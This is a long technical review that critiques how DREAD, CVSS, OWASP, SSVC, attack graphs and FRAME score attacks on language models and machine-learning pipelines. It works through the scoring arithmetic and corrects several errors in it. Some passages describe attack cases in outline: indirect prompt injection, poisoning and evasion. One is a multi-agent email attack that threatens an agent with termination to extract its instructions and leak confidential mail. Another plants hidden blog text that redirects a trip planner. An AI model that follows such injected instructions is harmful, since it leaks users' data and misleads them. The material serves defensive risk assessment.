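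The OWASP Risk Rating scores likelihood and impact separately. Likelihood has eight factors, four about the attackers (skill, motive, opportunity and number) and four about the vulnerability (ease of discovery, ease of exploit, awareness and intrusion detection). The assessor rates each from 0 to 9 and takes the average. Impact is the average of business factors such as financial damage, or of technical factors if the business consequences are unknown. An average below 3 is low, from 3 to below 6 is medium, and 6 or above is high. A grid then combines the two levels into a label from "Note" to "Critical". For instance, medium likelihood and high impact give "High".

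Unlike OWASP's method, the study used a scale that tops out at 10, averaged technical and business impact together, and multiplied likelihood by impact to get a number as well as a label. OWASP defines "skill" as the skill of the likely attackers, so a higher rating raises the likelihood. The study redefined it as the expertise an attack needs, but a higher rating still raises the likelihood, which makes a difficult attack look more likely than an easy one. An older discussion on OWASP's archived wiki, headed "Stop Edit War", corrects the same mistake. The study also changed "awareness" from the attackers' knowledge of the vulnerability to the defenders'.

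SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization) produces a priority instead of a score. According to CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute created it with CISA in 2019. It is the decision-tree method that CISA applied to EchoLeak. The study used the version for software suppliers, which CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Creation* sets out as four questions:

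| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Exploitation: has anyone used or demonstrated an attack? | None; public proof of concept; active |
| Utility: how useful is the attack to an attacker? | Laborious; efficient; super effective |
| Technical impact: how much control or information does it give? | Partial; total |
| Public safety impact | Minimal; significant |

Utility depends on whether attackers can automate the attack and how much value each target holds. The answers can combine in 36 ways (3 × 3 × 2 × 2), and the tree assigns each combination one of four outcomes: "Defer", "Scheduled", "Out-of-Cycle" or "Immediate". "Immediate" means that the supplier should develop a fix as fast as it can with all available resources.

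### One prompt injection under all four schemes

One of the 56 attacks is an indirect prompt injection that Greshake and colleagues published in 2023. Mansour Bahar and Wazan give these results:

| Scheme | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 | Perplexity | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREAD | 7.8 | 7.8 | 6.6 | 7.4 (High) |
| CVSS | 5.9 | 7.4 | 5.9 | 5.9 (Medium) |
| OWASP | 1.5 | 6.6 | 3.7 | 3.8 (High) |
| SSVC | Scheduled | Immediate | Immediate | Immediate |

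The combined DREAD ratings are 8 for damage, reproducibility and exploitability, 7 for affected users and 6 for discoverability:

DREAD = (8 + 8 + 8 + 7 + 6) ÷ 5 = 7.4

For CVSS, the combined answers describe an attack over the network that requires no privileges but does require special conditions and a user's help. Scope is unchanged, and the impact is low on confidentiality, high on integrity and zero on availability:

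Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 1.62

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − 0.78 × 0.44 × 1] = 4.22

Base score = 1.62 + 4.22 = 5.84 before rounding up, and so 5.9

Under the OWASP scheme, the attackers average 6.75 and the vulnerability 6.25, while technical impact averages 5.33 and business impact 6.25:

Likelihood = (6.75 + 6.25) ÷ 2 = 6.50

Impact = (5.33 + 6.25) ÷ 2 = 5.79

Score = 6.50 × 5.79 ÷ 10 = 3.8

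The paper omits the division by 10 from its formula but includes it in its scores. High likelihood and medium impact make the attack "High". If the researchers had followed OWASP's rule and used business impact alone, the score of 6.25 would have counted as high impact and the label would have been "Critical". In SSVC the attack is rated "Immediate" because it has a public proof of concept, is super effective, and has total technical impact and significant safety impact.

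Combining the ratings hides large disagreements between the systems. For one attack, GPT-4o rated the loss of confidentiality 0 in the OWASP scheme and the other two systems rated it 8, so the combined rating is 5. Perplexity's 8 also contradicts its own CVSS answer for the same attack, which put the confidentiality impact at "none". The three OWASP scores for this attack span 5.1 points, more than the 3.0-point range of the combined scores for all 56 attacks (1.9 to 4.9).

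Microsoft scored EchoLeak, also an indirect prompt injection, at 9.3 as a flaw in one specific product. The AI systems had no specific product to assess, so they could not determine how easy the attack would be or what data it would expose.

### Measuring the spread

The study judged each factor by how much its ratings varied among the eight attacks of each type. For numerical ratings it used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The damage ratings for the eight prompt injections are 8, 8, 7, 7, 8, 8, 7 and 7. Their mean is 7.5 and their standard deviation is 0.5, so the coefficient is 0.5 ÷ 7.5, or 6.7%.

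An average makes no sense for answers such as "low" and "high", so for CVSS and SSVC the study used entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of attacks with answer i. If all eight attacks have the same answer, H is 0. Attack complexity is low for three of the prompt injections and high for five, which gives

H = −(3/8 × log₂ 3/8 + 5/8 × log₂ 5/8) = 0.95

The maximum for a question with two answers is 1, and for one with three answers it is 1.58.

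By these measures, most factors varied little. In DREAD, the coefficient for damage was below 10% in five of the seven types, and most discoverability ratings were 5 or 6. Reproducibility varied more, with a coefficient of 17.6% for white-box jailbreaks. The paper also reports 21.1% for prompt injections, but the coefficient calculated from its ratings is 14.8%. In CVSS, 55 of the 56 attacks were given the attack vector "network", and attack complexity varied most. In SSVC, Mansour Bahar and Wazan count 53 attacks with a proof of concept, but their printed answers show 52, plus three attacks in active use and one with no known exploit.

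The SSVC outcomes support their complaint best. The printed results contain 47 attacks marked "Immediate", eight "Scheduled" and one "Defer". Every attack with a significant safety impact was marked "Immediate" and none of the others were, so the question about safety impact alone accounts for the split. A team using this list to plan its work would have 47 attacks with the same top priority.

CVSS distinguishes the attacks better than the figures for its separate factors suggest. The 56 base scores take 13 different values between 5.3 and 9.3, with 22 attacks rated medium, 32 high and two critical. Even among the eight prompt injections, scores range from 5.9 to 9.3.

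Measuring spread within each type also leaves out differences between types. Confidentiality impact is rated "high" for all 16 extraction and membership inference attacks and "none" for all eight evasion attacks. Its entropy is zero within six of the seven types but 1.41 across all 56 attacks. Confidentiality impact would help an owner decide whether to worry more about leaked data or wrong outputs.

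The coefficient of variation also rises as the mean falls, for the same spread of ratings. The integrity ratings for model extraction are all 1 or 2 out of 10, and their coefficient is about 35%. The damage ratings for prompt injection are all 7 or 8, which is an equally narrow range, but their coefficient is 6.7%. A factor can therefore appear to distinguish attacks well simply because it hardly applies to them.

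### From low spread to unsuitable scores

Similar attacks may deserve similar scores. Several of the eight white-box jailbreaks, for example, use the model's gradients to find an input that defeats its restrictions, and their consequences are much the same. A wide spread of scores also doesn't show that a scheme is good. Random whole numbers from 1 to 10 would give a coefficient of variation of about 52%, well above that of any DREAD factor.

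The rating procedure may also have removed differences. Llama's damage ratings for prompt injection have a coefficient of 12% and Perplexity's 13%, but averaging the three systems lowers it to 6.7%. GPT-4o's ratings were already that uniform. When GPT-4o gave two white-box jailbreaks identical OWASP ratings, the researchers asked it for distinct ones, and it changed three ratings by one point each. People also disagree when they score vulnerabilities, but here averaging narrowed the spread and prompting widened it, so it's hard to say how much of the result comes from the schemes themselves.

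A larger problem is that the study scored techniques without a deployment. DREAD scores depend partly on how many users an attack affects, and OWASP scores partly on how much money the company would lose, but the study had no users or company to assess. CERT/CC applies the supplier tree to a vulnerability in a particular product, and the study had no product either. CERT/CC also has a separate tree for organisations that run the software, which the study did not use. CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Deployment* explains that this tree takes into account the mission and safety risks of the systems involved. Deployment can matter as much as the choice of attack. The CVSS scores for prompt injection against the shop's chatbot and the mail agent were 3.8 points apart, while the lowest and highest scores among the 56 attacks were 4.0 points apart.

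The averages for each type, calculated from the scores in the paper, give a better reason to distrust the results:

| Attack type | DREAD | CVSS | OWASP | SSVC "Immediate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box jailbreak | 6.8 | 7.7 | 2.8 | 6 of 8 |
| Black-box jailbreak | 7.2 | 7.0 | 3.4 | 6 of 8 |
| Prompt injection | 7.1 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 7 of 8 |
| Evasion | 7.0 | 6.9 | 2.8 | 7 of 8 |
| Model extraction | 7.0 | 7.5 | 3.6 | 8 of 8 |
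| Membership inference | 6.8 | 8.2 | 3.7 | 6 of 8 |
| Poisoning | 7.2 | 7.2 | 4.2 | 7 of 8 |

Membership inference ranks first under CVSS and joint last under DREAD. Poisoning ranks first under the OWASP scheme, and only model extraction is rated "Immediate" throughout under SSVC. Some disagreement is reasonable because the schemes measure different things, but a security team would identify a different worst threat depending on which scheme it used.

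CVSS also rates white-box jailbreaks above black-box ones, although white-box attacks require a copy of the model's parameters. This ranking looks wrong for a company whose model is secret, even if some attacks developed on open models also work on closed ones. CVSS has no metric for the attacker's knowledge of the model, so assessors can only account for it indirectly, for example through attack complexity. This is a more convincing argument that the scheme fits language models badly, and it does not depend on spread.

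### Later tests

*LLM in the Middle*, a 2025 review, scored threats to systems built on language models under CVSS version 3.1 and the OWASP scheme and found the same clustering, with many threats at the same severity level. Most forms of jailbreak received the same ratings for impact and for exploitability or likelihood. The OWASP level was usually the higher of the two, with six threats rated critical under OWASP and none under CVSS. Mansour Bahar and Wazan's labels show the same difference, with 14 attacks rated critical under OWASP and two under CVSS. The review makes it less likely that the clustering was peculiar to one set of ratings, but it doesn't establish whether the threats deserved different scores.

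*SkillVetBench* (2026) scored individual add-on "skills" for AI agents using CVSS version 4.0 and a new scale designed for such skills. Average CVSS scores for the seven categories of harmful skill ranged from 1.84 for data exposure to 4.54 for memory poisoning. That range is wider than the one between attack types in the 2024 study, though the CVSS version and the items both differ. On one of the new scale's five dimensions, scored from 0 to 3, averages for the same categories ranged only from 2.00 to 2.19, so that dimension would do worse than CVSS if judged by spread. *SkillVetBench* instead argues for the new scale on the grounds that CVSS gives low scores to data exposure and supply-chain problems because it doesn't account for how the harm comes about, for example through instructions that make an agent send data out.

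Another response is to score whole attack paths, as *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) does, since paths can differ in ways that single attacks do not.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test would compare the scores with a ranking made without them. Experts could read a description of a particular system, then say which attack in each pair they would fix first. Other people would score the same attacks under each scheme, and the researchers would measure how closely each scheme's ranking matched the experts'. Low spread would be a flaw only if the experts saw large differences between attacks that a scheme scored nearly equally. OWASP recommends a similar comparison to its users, who can adjust the scores until the results match a team of experts' ratings.

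The test would also need several deployments and several independent raters per attack. Researchers could then check whether scores differ more between attacks than between raters. The OWASP scores for indirect prompt injection give reason to doubt that they do.

Expert opinion can be wrong, so data on outcomes would be better still. Mansour Bahar and Wazan suggest adding success rates to future schemes, but a scheme that used those rates could not then be validated against them. Records of real attacks would avoid that problem, though they would be scarce for this set because the study rated only three of its 56 attacks as in active use.

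## An attack graph for a model-training and prediction pipeline

Mansour Bahar and Wazan scored each attack by itself, without considering a particular system. An attack graph shows which sequences of steps could take an attacker from first access to a goal in one specific system. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) applies attack graphs to a pipeline that trains a model and serves its predictions. *ACM Computing Surveys* published a later version in 2023.

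Existing tools treated a training set like any other file on a server, so they could not represent an attacker altering it to change the decisions of a model running on another machine. Bitton and colleagues added a severity score for attacks on models and a set of rules that lets an existing attack-graph tool include such attacks.

### Severity scores from pairwise comparisons

The severity score is modeled on CVSS but has its own four categories: what access and knowledge the attacker needs, what impact the attack has, how complex it is against a given pipeline, and how well it performs. Each category is divided into finer attributes. Access, for example, ranges from being able to alter an object in front of a camera to having the deployed model's file.

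Eight experts in security and attacks on machine learning set the weights through the analytic hierarchy process, which calculates weights from paired comparisons. An expert compares two attributes at a time, judging, for instance, which is harder for an attacker to obtain and by how much, on a nine-level scale. The hierarchy keeps the questionnaire short because experts compare only attributes at the same level. Comparing every pair of 20 attributes would take 190 questions, but dividing them into four groups of five would take 46, with 10 for each group and 6 to compare the groups.

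The answers form a matrix M, in which each entry is the ratio between two attributes. The weights w are the solution of

M w = λ w

for the largest possible λ. If an expert's n attributes have perfectly consistent ratios, λ equals n. The consistency ratio measures how far λ exceeds that:

Consistency ratio = [(λ − n) ÷ (n − 1)] ÷ (the average of the same quantity for random answers)

Suppose an expert judges the model file 3 times as hard to obtain as the training data, and the training data 3 times as hard to obtain as a similar public dataset. The model file should then be 9 times as hard to obtain as the public dataset. If the expert says it is 5 times as hard instead, λ is 3.04 and the consistency ratio is about 0.03, which is acceptable. The weights are then 0.64 for the model file, 0.26 for the training data and 0.10 for the public dataset. If the expert says 3 times, the ratio is about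 0.12.

Bitton and colleagues set the limit for inconsistency at 0.1 and asked any expert who exceeded it to revise their answers. All eight experts ended up below the limit, as the procedure required, so their consistency is not evidence that their judgements were right.

Agreement between the experts is more informative. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.75, and Bitton and colleagues count anything above 0.6 as strong. With eight raters, 0.75 corresponds to an average rank correlation of 0.71 between pairs of experts. The experts therefore largely agreed on which attributes matter most. Two assessors could still disagree about whether a particular attack has those attributes, and the CVSS users studied by Wunder and colleagues often disagreed on this kind of judgment.

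The score of an attack is a weighted average over its attributes. Demands on the attacker lower it, while impact and good performance raise it. Some of the results are:

| Attack | Main requirement | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Model extraction through queries | Ability to query the model | 8.0 |
| Evasion using only the model's labels | Ability to query the model | 7.9 |
| Evasion using the model's confidence in each label | Ability to query and see the confidence values | 7.6 |
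| Evasion with full knowledge of the model | Knowledge of the whole pipeline | 6.9 |
| Poisoning for general errors, without full knowledge | Ability to alter training data | 6.8 |
| Poisoning for chosen errors, without full knowledge | Ability to alter training data | 6.3 |
| Poisoning with full knowledge of the model | Ability to alter training data and knowledge of the whole pipeline | 5.6 |

Black-box evasion ranks high because the attacker needs very little access. In the label-only version, the attacker sends altered inputs and uses the resulting label changes to find a small alteration that makes the model misclassify. Poisoning ranks low because it requires write access to the training set. The experts gave the attacker's requirements more weight than impact, so the serious consequences of a poisoned model did not make up for the difficulty of the attack.

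This ranking avoids an odd result from the test of general schemes, in which CVSS rated white-box jailbreaks above black-box ones. But it still describes attacks in general. Poisoning scores low because it requires access to the training data, yet a company that retrains its model on public uploads gives everyone that access. The attack graph can account for this because it derives the attacker's access from the facts of the deployment.

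### Facts, rules and the shape of the graph

Bitton and colleagues extended MulVAL, a tool for ordinary computer networks that Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel introduced in their 2005 paper *MulVAL*. It combines published vulnerability records with a description of the network and can follow an attack across several machines. An earlier tool produced graphs that grew exponentially, even for networks of moderate size. *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation* describes the logical attack graphs that MulVAL uses instead, whose size is only polynomial in the size of the network.

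MulVAL takes facts and rules as input. A fact is a statement about the system, such as "the web server accepts connections from the internet" or "the web server's software has a certain flaw." A rule gives a conclusion and the conditions for it. MulVAL applies the rules to the facts, and each conclusion can then satisfy a condition in another rule.

Under the rule for evasion using only labels, a malicious person can make a model in the pipeline give a wrong output if the model is vulnerable to evasion and the person knows what task it performs, can query it, and can see its decisions.

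The assessor has to supply the fact that the model is vulnerable to evasion. According to CERT/CC's note on gradient descent, any neural network trained in the usual way is vulnerable, so the rule will produce an attack path to almost any classifier that outsiders can query.

The rule for poisoning without full knowledge has ten conditions. The attacker needs data similar to the training set to build a substitute model and use it to prepare poisoned examples. The attacker must also be able to write to the training data and its labels, and to send some queries to the finished model. The pipeline must retrain its model regularly, because poisoned data affects a model only if the model is trained on it.

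In the graph, every use of a rule is an AND node, because all its conditions must hold. Every conclusion is an OR node, because any one rule that leads to it is enough to establish it. Several paths can share a node, whereas an attack tree usually repeats the shared steps.

### How likelihood passes through the graph

Bitton and colleagues define the risk at a node a as

Risk(a) = I(a) × LH(a)

where I(a) is the impact of compromising the asset at that node and LH(a) is the likelihood that the attacker gets there. For a conventional vulnerability, the likelihood comes from access complexity, a metric in version 2 of CVSS: 0.71 if complexity is low, 0.61 if it is medium and 0.35 if it is high. For an attack on the model, it comes from how well the attack performs, using the same three numbers. Every other fact has a likelihood of 1.

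At an AND node, the likelihoods multiply:

LH(AND) = LH(a₁) × LH(a₂) × … × LH(aₙ)

At an OR node with two incoming routes, the formula is

LH(OR) = LH(a₁) + LH(a₂) − LH(a₁) × LH(a₂)

The subtraction avoids counting twice the cases in which both routes succeed. With more than two routes, the formula subtracts the product of the probabilities for each pair of routes, adds the product for each group of three, and continues alternating for larger groups. Both formulas require the steps to be independent, but an attacker who can take over a web server is probably also better than average at attacking a database.

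These likelihoods assume that somebody attacks. The calculation does not include how often attacks happen, so the result is not the chance of an incident in a year or any other period.

### Two ways to fool one classifier

Bitton and colleagues demonstrated the method on an invented company network. A web server and a prediction service are exposed to the internet. A data store, a training server and a model repository are behind a second firewall. The training server produces a new model from the store's data every hour. The web server runs a version of Apache with a flaw that lets outsiders run code on the server, and the data store is open to SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query. The attacker wants the model to give a wrong output for a chosen input.

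To keep the graph readable, the demonstration includes only two attack techniques. For direct evasion, the attacker connects to the prediction service, poses as an ordinary client to get query access, and searches for an input that fools the model. The attack performs at a medium level, with a likelihood of 0.61, which the paper rounds to 0.6. Its impact is tampering, valued at 0.33:

Risk of direct evasion = 0.6 × 0.33 = 0.20

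For poisoning, the attacker reaches the web server, takes control of it through the Apache flaw and uses it to connect to the data store. The attacker then changes the training data through SQL injection and waits for the next model. The Apache flaw has low complexity (0.71), the SQL injection has medium complexity (0.61), and the poisoning itself performs poorly (0.35). The impact is tampering plus denial of service, valued at 0.66:

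Risk of poisoning = 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 × 0.66 = 0.10

Direct evasion therefore ranks first despite its lower impact, and Bitton and colleagues conclude that the owner should deal with it first. Poisoning ranks lower because the attacker faces more obstacles. The three likelihoods on its path multiply to 0.15, about a quarter of the likelihood of direct evasion.

The example scores each path separately. Since both lead to the same goal, the OR formula can also give the likelihood that at least one succeeds:

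0.61 + 0.15 − 0.61 × 0.15 = 0.67

Removing direct evasion would lower the joint figure from 0.67 to 0.15, while removing poisoning would lower it only to 0.61. But the joint figure doesn't account for the difference in impact between the two attacks, which is the main reason to worry about poisoning.

The relative size of the two risks is also a poor guide to what the owner should do. The model can't be patched against evasion, and if adversarial training brought the attack's performance down from medium to low, the risk of direct evasion would fall from 0.20 to 0.12, a reduction of a little under 0.09. Installing a fixed version of Apache takes far less work and removes the poisoning path's entire risk of 0.10. The owner might still want to close the connection from the web server to the data store. The second firewall also lets the prediction service reach the store, so a future flaw in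 that service's software could open another route to the training data.

### When the conventional flaws are certain to work

A likelihood of 0.71 is the highest the method allows for a conventional flaw. This seems too low for a server that has not been updated when a reliable attack is freely available. An owner who found both flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities might reasonably set their likelihoods to 1:

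Risk of poisoning = 1 × 1 × 0.35 × 0.66 = 0.23

Poisoning now ranks above direct evasion. The two paths tie when the two conventional flaws have a joint likelihood of 0.87, or about 0.93 each, so the order changes only when both flaws are nearly certain.

The result also depends on how the method values impact. The figures of 0.33 and 0.66 give each kind of harm a weight of one third, but the experts weighted them unequally, at 0.066 for tampering, 0.024 for denial of service and 0.081 for information disclosure. Rescaled to add up to 1, these weights give 0.39 for tampering alone and 0.53 for tampering plus denial of service. The paper is also inconsistent about this type of poisoning, which its list of attacks classifies as tampering only, while the worked example adds denial of service.

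| Assumptions | Direct evasion | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| As in the worked example | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Apache flaw certain to work | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| SQL injection certain to work | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Both certain to work | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Both certain, with the experts' impact weights | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Both certain, with poisoning as tampering only | 0.20 | 0.12 |

Poisoning ranks above direct evasion in only one row, and that row uses an impact value that conflicts with both the experts' weights and the paper's own list. If the assessor corrects the value, direct evasion still ranks first, even when exploiting the conventional flaws is certain to succeed.

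The table also shows that the experts' work has little effect on the final estimate. The graph includes the attacker's requirements, which the experts weighted most heavily, only as conditions that either hold or do not. This is sensible, because also multiplying by a severity score would count the difficulty of access twice. But the example also replaces the experts' impact weights with equal thirds. The agreement of 0.75 is therefore almost no evidence of whether 0.20 and 0.10 are good estimates.

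### Weights that are not probabilities

The numbers 0.71, 0.61 and 0.35 come from the version 2 base score, where

Exploitability = 20 × access vector × access complexity × authentication

For the easiest flaw to exploit, these weights are 1.0, 0.71 and 0.704, which give an exploitability of 10.0. The value 0.71 was chosen to make the scale's maximum 10. It is not based on counts of attacks and does not mean that 71% of attempts succeed.

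Using the complexity score as a probability makes an attack on the most difficult flaw about half as likely to succeed as one on the easiest, although real differences are probably much larger. It also makes long paths less likely to succeed, even when every step is easy. Five low-complexity flaws in a row give a probability of 0.71⁵ = 0.18, even if an automated program could exploit all five in a minute.

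The NVD also stopped producing version 2 scores, the input used here, for new records in July 2022, according to its *Retirement of CVSS v2*. For a newer flaw, an assessor could use attack complexity from version 3.1, but that metric has only two values, low (0.77) and high (0.44), with no "medium". The risk of poisoning becomes 0.14 if "low" replaces "medium" for the SQL injection, or 0.08 if "high" does.

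For attacks on the model there is a plainer problem. The 2021 paper prints the likelihoods for attack performance in the same order as those for access complexity, with 0.35 for high performance and 0.71 for low. Read literally, the better an attack works, the less likely it is to succeed. The worked example does the opposite and gives the low-performing poisoning attack 0.35, which makes more sense. The printed values look like a copying error, but an owner who programmed them as printed would get

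Risk of poisoning = 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.71 × 0.66 = 0.203

against 0.201 for direct evasion. The two paths would be practically tied, with poisoning slightly ahead, and nothing in the output would reveal the mistake.

No test compares these estimates with real attacks, or even with a team of testers attacking a real pipeline. The demonstration shows that the graph can link a flaw in Apache to a wrong prediction, which a list of separate scores cannot do, but it is much weaker evidence that the numbers on the paths are accurate. An owner could still use the graph to find a missing firewall rule without relying on those numbers.

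### Rules that need upkeep

MulVAL can find only attacks that someone has written rules for, so the estimate leaves out any technique without a rule, however dangerous it is. Bitton and colleagues acknowledge that the tool requires a lot of maintenance, since each new technique needs new conditions and conclusions.

Tayouri, Baum and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage*, collected the existing extensions and matched all their rules to techniques in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on ordinary networks. They used the result to find techniques that no rule covered. Before relying on a graph, an owner could match its rules to ATLAS in the same way to learn which attacks the estimate leaves out.

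Language models may reduce the work. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes two systems that extract attack steps from reports about real threats. Aurora translates the reports into a formal planning language. MM-AttackKG uses both the text and the diagrams in the reports, and it labels the steps with ATT&CK techniques. Somebody would still have to check the output, because a single wrong condition can add a false path to the graph or hide a real one.

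The facts also need to be kept up to date, because opening a port for a day or switching from monthly to hourly retraining can change which paths exist. The demonstration leaves out A/B testing, in which a company tries a new model on a small share of live traffic before adopting it, even though the experts considered this the greatest obstacle to an attacker among the pipeline features they compared. An owner who uses A/B testing would need to add it to the facts and the rules, or the graph will overestimate the danger of poisoning.

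### NIST's work on cause and effect

Researchers working with NIST have questioned whether methods designed for networks can represent attacks on models well enough. In *Attacks on ML Systems*, Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argued that existing risk-analysis frameworks are no longer very suitable and set out a vision for a new one. *Modeling and Security Analysis of Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Singhal, 2025) models how one event in such a system causes another. According to NIST's summary, existing analyses cannot properly handle the new causal relationships, and the paper develops its alternative through a running example.

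Poisoning is difficult to represent in an attack graph. In a network attack, each step usually gives the attacker something definite, such as the right to run programs on a server. Altering training data changes how a later model behaves, perhaps only slightly, but gives the attacker no new rights. The size of the change depends on the amount of altered data and the rest of the training set. Bitton and colleagues' rule requires "limited" write access to the training data without specifying how many examples that means. A hundred altered records might ruin a model trained on a thousand and have no noticeable effect on one trained on a billion, but under this rule the graph would show the same path for both.

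### Attack graphs for systems of several agents

In *ATAG*, Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025) extended MulVAL to applications in which several language-model agents pass work to one another. Two of these researchers had also worked on the pipeline method. ATAG's facts specify which agent receives the user's request, which agents exchange messages, and each agent's tools, model and missing protections.

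The researchers built a vulnerability database that links attacks on particular models to OWASP's risks and ATLAS techniques. It had 44 records covering 37 model versions, drawn from three papers and their own attacks. That is barely more than one record per version, so a model may appear safe mainly because few people have tested it. An owner who moves to a newer model might find no matching records, and the graph would lose its attack paths even if the same attacks still worked.

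Many records include a published success rate, which ATAG uses as the likelihood in place of CVSS weights. One record lists a 64% success rate for an attack on a version of Llama 3 that plants a malicious file among the documents the model searches. A success rate is at least a measured frequency, though of attempts in someone else's test. ATAG multiplies the values along a path. Three steps at 64% would give

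0.64 × 0.64 × 0.64 = 0.26

When several routes lead to the same goal, ATAG takes the highest value instead of combining them. Two routes at 0.5 each therefore give 0.5, whereas Bitton and colleagues' formula would give 0.75. ATAG also scores individual agents by multiplying the success rate by the agent's number of connections to other agents. An agent with six connections and a 30% success rate scores 1.8, while one with two connections and an 80% rate scores 1.6. The number of connections is only a rough substitute for impact, since an agent with a single connection may be the one that can send money.

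Gandhi and colleagues tried ATAG on two applications, both running entirely on GPT-4o mini. In a trip planner, one agent reads the request, another researches the destination on the web and a third writes the itinerary. The attacker adds an instruction to prefer a certain travel blog, which contains hidden text recommending a "restaurant" at a place the attacker has chosen. The finished itinerary sends the traveller there. Because all three agents run on the same model, malicious text that works on one is probably more likely than usual to work on the next. If so, multiplying their separate success rates would understate the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

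The other application answers email and closely resembles the mail agent described earlier. An orchestrator assigns work to agents that fetch, categorise, prioritise and answer messages. The attacker first sends test emails to see which ones get a reply, and infers that something filters the mail. The next email threatens the categorising agent with termination and tells it to include its own instructions in its output. The answering agent then mails that output back. A final email, marked urgent, asks the application to search the last week's messages for words such as "Confidential". The reply contains the subject, sender and first 50 characters of each message found.

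ATAG's graphs contained both attacks. Gandhi and colleagues regard this as validation, but the rules they print closely follow the steps of these attacks, including one rule for "stressful manipulation", so the graphs were almost certain to contain them. A stronger test would be to write the rules first, have a separate team attack a new application, and count how many of the successful paths the graph had predicted.

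The rules also treat protections as all or nothing. An agent that cleans its input does not meet the condition for prompt injection, so a filter that stopped half of all attempts would remove the path just as a perfect one would. In the email application, every path begins with a prompt injection against the orchestrator, so adding a filter for the requests typed to the orchestrator would remove every path from the graph. But the attacker's text arrives in the mail that the fetching agent collects, so the filter might never process it.

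## FRAME: attack scores from a questionnaire and published success rates

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, August 2025) scores each of 78 attacks on a machine-learning system from 0 to 10 and ranks them. It combines success rates from papers published since 2010 with a questionnaire about the system. The questionnaire's answers come in degrees, whereas ATAG treats each protection as either present or absent. FRAME is intended for owners who know their system well but not the research on attacking models, so software does everything after the questionnaire.

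### The questionnaire and the attack map

Each assessment covers one system and one type of attacker, such as a customer or an employee, because the answers depend on what the attacker can access. Of the 33 questions, 18 concern the conditions for an attack, such as how easily the attacker could alter the training data or how much of the model's output they can see. Eleven concern the severity of particular harms, such as a wrong output for an input the attacker chose. The last four cover the model's architecture, task, type of data and field of use. ChatGPT rewrites the questions to suit the system. For a model that scores product reviews, a question about manipulating the model's inputs becomes one about submitting new reviews.

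FRAME converts the answers about conditions and harms to numbers between 0 and 1. Shapira and colleagues don't explain how and keep the owners' answers confidential, so outsiders can't recalculate the published scores from the start.

A fixed map, which the researchers built from the literature and refined with experts, connects each attack to the conditions it depends on and the harms it causes. For example, evasion by an attacker who sees only the model's decisions depends on how easily the attacker can submit inputs, how well the system checks them, how much feedback the system gives, and whether the model relies on hand-made features such as a review's length. One of the white-box poisoning attacks depends on ten conditions. A few rules then give impossible attacks a score of zero. If a system reveals only decisions, for example, these include every attack that needs the model's confidence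 values.

The 78 attacks include no prompt injections or jailbreaks, although an owner can select "LLM" as a task. FRAME would still rank attacks for the mail agent described earlier, but the ranking would omit prompt injection, the attack the agent's owner has most reason to fear.

### Calculating one score

The feasibility of an attack is the product of the scores for its conditions:

F = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

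An attack with many conditions therefore tends to have a lower feasibility score. If every condition scores 0.8, an attack with four conditions has a feasibility of 0.41 and one with ten has 0.11.

FRAME calculates F separately for digital attacks, such as sending an input over a network, and physical ones, such as putting a sticker on a road sign. It then takes the logarithm and rescales it:

N = [log(F + ε) − min] ÷ (max − min)

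Here min and max are the lowest and highest values of log(F + ε) among attacks in the same mode, so the least feasible attack gets 0 and the most feasible gets 1. The small constant ε keeps the logarithm defined when F is zero.

The next number is the success rate, R. FRAME looks for records of the same attack on the same kind of system, and if it finds any, it uses only those. Otherwise it relaxes the criteria step by step, puts the records it finds at each step into a batch, and takes a weighted average:

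R = (w₁B₁ + w₂B₂ + …) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Bᵢ is the average success rate in batch i, and wᵢ is a preset weight that is larger for closer matches. Suppose nothing matches exactly, a close batch averages 90% with a weight of 2, and a looser batch averages 60% with a weight of 1. R is then (2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.6) ÷ 3, or 0.80. Because each weight applies to a whole batch, regardless of its size, a close batch containing one paper's result counts for more than a looser batch containing fifty.

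Feasibility and success rate give the likelihood, which FRAME combines across the two modes:

L = N × R in each mode

L overall = 1 − (1 − L digital) × (1 − L physical)

As in the attack graph, this likelihood assumes that somebody attacks.

The paper prints the last two formulas as follows, where h₁, h₂ and so on are the owner's ratings of the harms:

I = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × …

Score = 10 × L × I, with a ceiling of 10

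An invented review model shows how the steps fit together. The conditions for evasion score 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so F is 0.25. The most feasible digital attack on the system has an F of 0.5 and the least feasible 0.005. Leaving out ε and using base-10 logarithms:

N = (−0.602 + 2.301) ÷ (−0.301 + 2.301) = 0.85

L = 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

Nobody can carry out this attack physically, so 0.68 is also the overall likelihood. The owner considers the harm severe and rates it 0.8:

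I = 1 − 0.8 = 0.2

Score = 10 × 0.68 × 0.2 = 1.36

If the owner had rated the harm at only 0.2, the score would have been 5.44. A harm with the maximum rating of 1 would have produced a score of zero. The printed formula therefore falls as harm rises, while the text beside it states that impact increases with both the number of harms and their severity. The simplest repair is to subtract the product from 1:

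I = 1 − (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × …

For an attack with one harm, this makes the impact equal to the owner's rating, and the example scores 5.44. The impact rises quickly when an attack has several harms. FRAME links general poisoning attacks to three harms. If the owner rates each one 0.5, the impact is 0.875, higher than for a single harm rated 0.8.

### A model that ranks product reviews

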